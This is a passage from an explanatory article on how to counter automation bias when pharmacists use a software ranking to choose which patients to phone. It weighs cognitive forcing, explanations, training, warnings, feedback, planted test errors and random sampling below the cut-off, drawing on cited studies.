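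### Prompts to pause or give a reason

The software could also lock the "call" button for a few seconds or ask the pharmacist what in the record supports phoning the patient. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick acceptance of the advice. Another such measure is asking for the pharmacist's judgement before showing the advice.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that in earlier research on one-off decisions, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard and so may need the prompt most.

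Asking for a reason only after an override, as Lyell and colleagues' software and the nine pharmacies' dispensing software did, makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A team that wants more checking could also ask for a reason when pharmacists accept a patient's ranking. At a minute each, giving reasons for 100 patients would take 100 minutes, or about as long as three or four calls. Asking about a random tenth of those patients would take ten minutes. No trial seems to have tested either rule on a ranking.

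Asking staff to explain their decisions may reveal over-reliance on an algorithm without preventing it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw an AI's assessment and explained any changes they made. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and sometimes that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A useful prompt would therefore require a fact from the patient's record, such as the date of the last hospital letter, because a pharmacist can write "high risk" without opening the record.

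### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Another option is to list the facts that raised each patient's score beside the patient's name. Staff can read them in only a few seconds, and the approach seems sensible because a pharmacist who knows why a patient ranks highly can check whether the reason holds.

Explanations have sometimes made people more willing to accept an AI's wrong recommendations, according to research that *AI Watchdog* cites. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas, 2026) suggests that some remedies backfire because they make the AI seem better suited to the task than it is.

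Other studies of explanations had better results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study using written radiology cases, found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians notice and correct a language model's errors. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, though the reflection may have mattered as much as the explanations.

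The man whose cardiologist stopped his blood-pressure tablets shows why errors in a ranking are hard to catch. The explanation beside his name would be "no refill for three months", which is true. A pharmacist could confirm it in seconds and feel that she had checked the rank. To find the error, she would have to look for the reason he had stopped, which is in a note the software never used, so the explanation can't point her to it.

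For patients on the screen, showing what the score left out, for example "two hospital letters not read", would probably help more, because the pharmacist would then know where to look.

### Training and warnings

Clinicians trained to use AI can still be misled by wrong advice. In a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians who had received AI training assessed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that they averaged 84.9% when ChatGPT's answers were free of errors and 73.3% when the researchers had inserted serious ones. The training had lasted 20 hours, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the wrong advice affected only those who consulted ChatGPT, it lowered their average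 score by about 17 points, compared with about 12 across all participants.

The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have done some good. It would take up a lot of staff time in a pharmacy, because one pharmacist can make 43 calls in 20 hours. A short warning takes almost no time, but it didn't protect most of the students in Lyell and colleagues' study.

A warning about a particular answer looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three cases contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage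 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is the best result for any remedy tested on health professionals here, but it doesn't show that the physicians checked more carefully. The traffic light gave them new information about which answers were likely to be wrong, partly by showing uncertainty, so they may have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure.

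A pharmacy could run a second, independently built score and mark patients on whom the two disagree. If it marked 20 patients a month, carefully reviewing each one again for five minutes would take 100 minutes, as long as three or four calls. But two scores built from the same records would usually make the same mistake about a scanned letter, so the patient would not be marked. The second score would need different data, such as hospital admissions.

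### Feedback that physicians did not learn from

Pharmacists might get better at overriding if they learned how their earlier overrides turned out, though an experiment with physicians gives reason for doubt. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. AI labels marked half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

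The labels were uninformative because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. A second experiment, with 118 physicians, used a drug that had no effect, so 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
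|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about ten more patients untreated in the "low sensitivity" group than in the other group. As a result, about five fewer patients per physician recovered, and 60 rounds of feedback didn't remove the effect.

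The physicians had no other information about the patients and no reason at first to think the AI was faulty, so it was reasonable for them to start by trusting the labels. But by treating fewer "low sensitivity" patients, they gave themselves fewer chances to see the drug work in that group. An outreach team does the same when it calls only highly ranked patients.

Feedback might work better as a monthly summary, so that pharmacists don't have to keep count in their heads as the physicians did. The team would first need outcomes for some of the patients it removed. Suppose it removes ten patients from each monthly list but still calls three of them, chosen at random. These calls take 83 minutes a month and produce 36 outcomes in a year. If 27 of those removals prove right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 86%. The team would then know roughly how often its removals are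 right, but not which pharmacist makes the best ones.

### Planted errors

A pharmacy could keep staff alert by planting wrong advice, as researchers do to measure automation bias. For example, the software might put five patients who don't need a call near the top of each list. If the pharmacist tried to call one of them, the software would stop the call and show a message revealing the test. No trial seems to have tested this on an outreach ranking.

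Reading the five records would take 25 minutes, about as long as one call. The team would learn very little about attention from a single list, because catching two of five errors is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. After a year, the team would have results for 60 planted errors. By then, pharmacists might have learned to recognise the kind of error that managers tend to plant, and they might trust correct ranks less.

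The method suits only commission errors. To test for omission errors, the team would have to move a patient in need of help below the cut-off and wait to see whether anyone noticed. That would be hard to justify unless another pharmacist was already looking after the patient.

### Fifty patients from below the cut-off

Reviewing a random sample from the bottom of the list addresses omission errors without hiding any patients. In the invented service, 140 of the 1,850 patients who never appear on the screen (about 7.6%) would benefit from a call. If the team reviews 50 of the 1,850 at random each month, it should find about four who would benefit. The number will usually vary by chance between one and eight, and about 2% of samples will include none.

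Suppose a pharmacist can tell from the record who would benefit. Reading 50 records takes just over four hours, and calling the four patients takes another hour and a half. The team could make about 12 ordinary calls in that time. If it drops the last 12 patients in the top 100 to make time, and they benefit about as often as those just below them (30%), it loses about four useful calls and gains about four.

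The six hours the team spends on the sample therefore add almost nothing to the total number of patients helped, but they produce an estimate of how many people the ranking misses. If four of the 50 sampled patients would benefit, the best estimate is that 148 patients below the screen would benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 360. If the rate stays the same, the interval should narrow to roughly 100 to 180 after 12 monthly samples.

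A manager could use this number to argue for more staff or to decide whether to replace the ranking. If 15 of the 50 would benefit, patients nobody sees would be as likely to need calls as those ranked 101 to 150, so the ranking would no longer be useful at that point in the list.

Knowing why the ranking missed the four patients may be more useful than knowing how many it missed. Each patient in the sample represents 37 in the unseen group. If one of the four has a scanned discharge letter that the software couldn't use, there may be dozens of others, and the team can search for scanned letters directly. Levivien and colleagues' check of low-scoring French prescriptions similarly revealed information that the tool didn't use.

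The woman at rank 900 has a 2.7% chance of being in any one sample and a 28% chance over a year, so she shouldn't have to rely on being sampled. The team could improve her chances by drawing half the sample from patients with unread documents or missing test results. It would then have to give those patients less weight when estimating how many people the ranking misses, or the estimate would be too high.

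Pharmacists may not be able to judge need from the record alone. If so, the team would have to phone all 50 patients, which would take 23 hours, half its time for the month. It might only have time to phone a sample of ten.

If pharmacists judge patients before seeing their ranks, the software can mix the sample into the daily list, as in the blind audit, so that being on the list isn't itself a recommendation.

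### Where an hour of reading helps most

Every remedy takes time from calls, so the team also has to decide which patients deserve a person's attention. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat this as a problem of dividing cases between people and a machine. Their aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

total error = sum of g(x) over cases left to the algorithm + sum of f(x, k) over cases given to people

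Here g(x) is the algorithm's error on case x, and f(x, k) is the error people make on that case when they spend k units of effort. Effort can be measured in minutes or in the number of doctors who review the case, and the total across all cases can't exceed what is available. People should get the cases where their effort reduces error most compared with leaving the case to the algorithm, which aren't necessarily the cases with the highest predicted risk.

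Raghu and colleagues divided photographs of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose damage from diabetes, between doctors and an algorithm. Working alone, the doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the photographs lowered the error to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from having more doctors look at each photograph that wasn't given to the algorithm. Models that predicted where the doctors and the algorithm would err helped the researchers pick out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes.

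This calculation used grades that doctors had already given without seeing the algorithm's answers, so automation bias couldn't affect it. Outreach also differs because a patient whom the software ranks low gets no call, while an eye photograph left to the algorithm still gets a diagnosis.

The same reasoning still helps with the invented service. At five minutes a record, a pharmacist can read 12 records in an hour. If she always judges them correctly, the hour produces very different results depending on which records she reads:

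| Records read | What one hour finds on average |
|---|---|
| Ranks 1 to 100 | 6.6 needless calls, which would have taken about 2.5 hours |
| Ranks 101 to 150 | 3.6 patients who would benefit |
| The search for new anticoagulants without follow-up | 3.6 patients who would benefit |
| Random patients below rank 150 | 0.9 patients who would benefit |

The team should start with the top 100, because reading those records frees more time than it takes. It can use that time for the next 50 names and for targeted searches. Reading records at random is a poor way to find patients, so the random sample should be only as large as the estimate requires. But the team needs that sample to fill in the last row of such a table for its own service.

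Rushing to make time for these changes would be a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that a countdown increased the AI's influence on pathologists, although wrong advice overturned too few correct answers to show whether time pressure made such reversals more common. A team that adds six hours of checking should therefore plan for 12 fewer calls, because fitting in all 100 calls would leave less time to question each rank.
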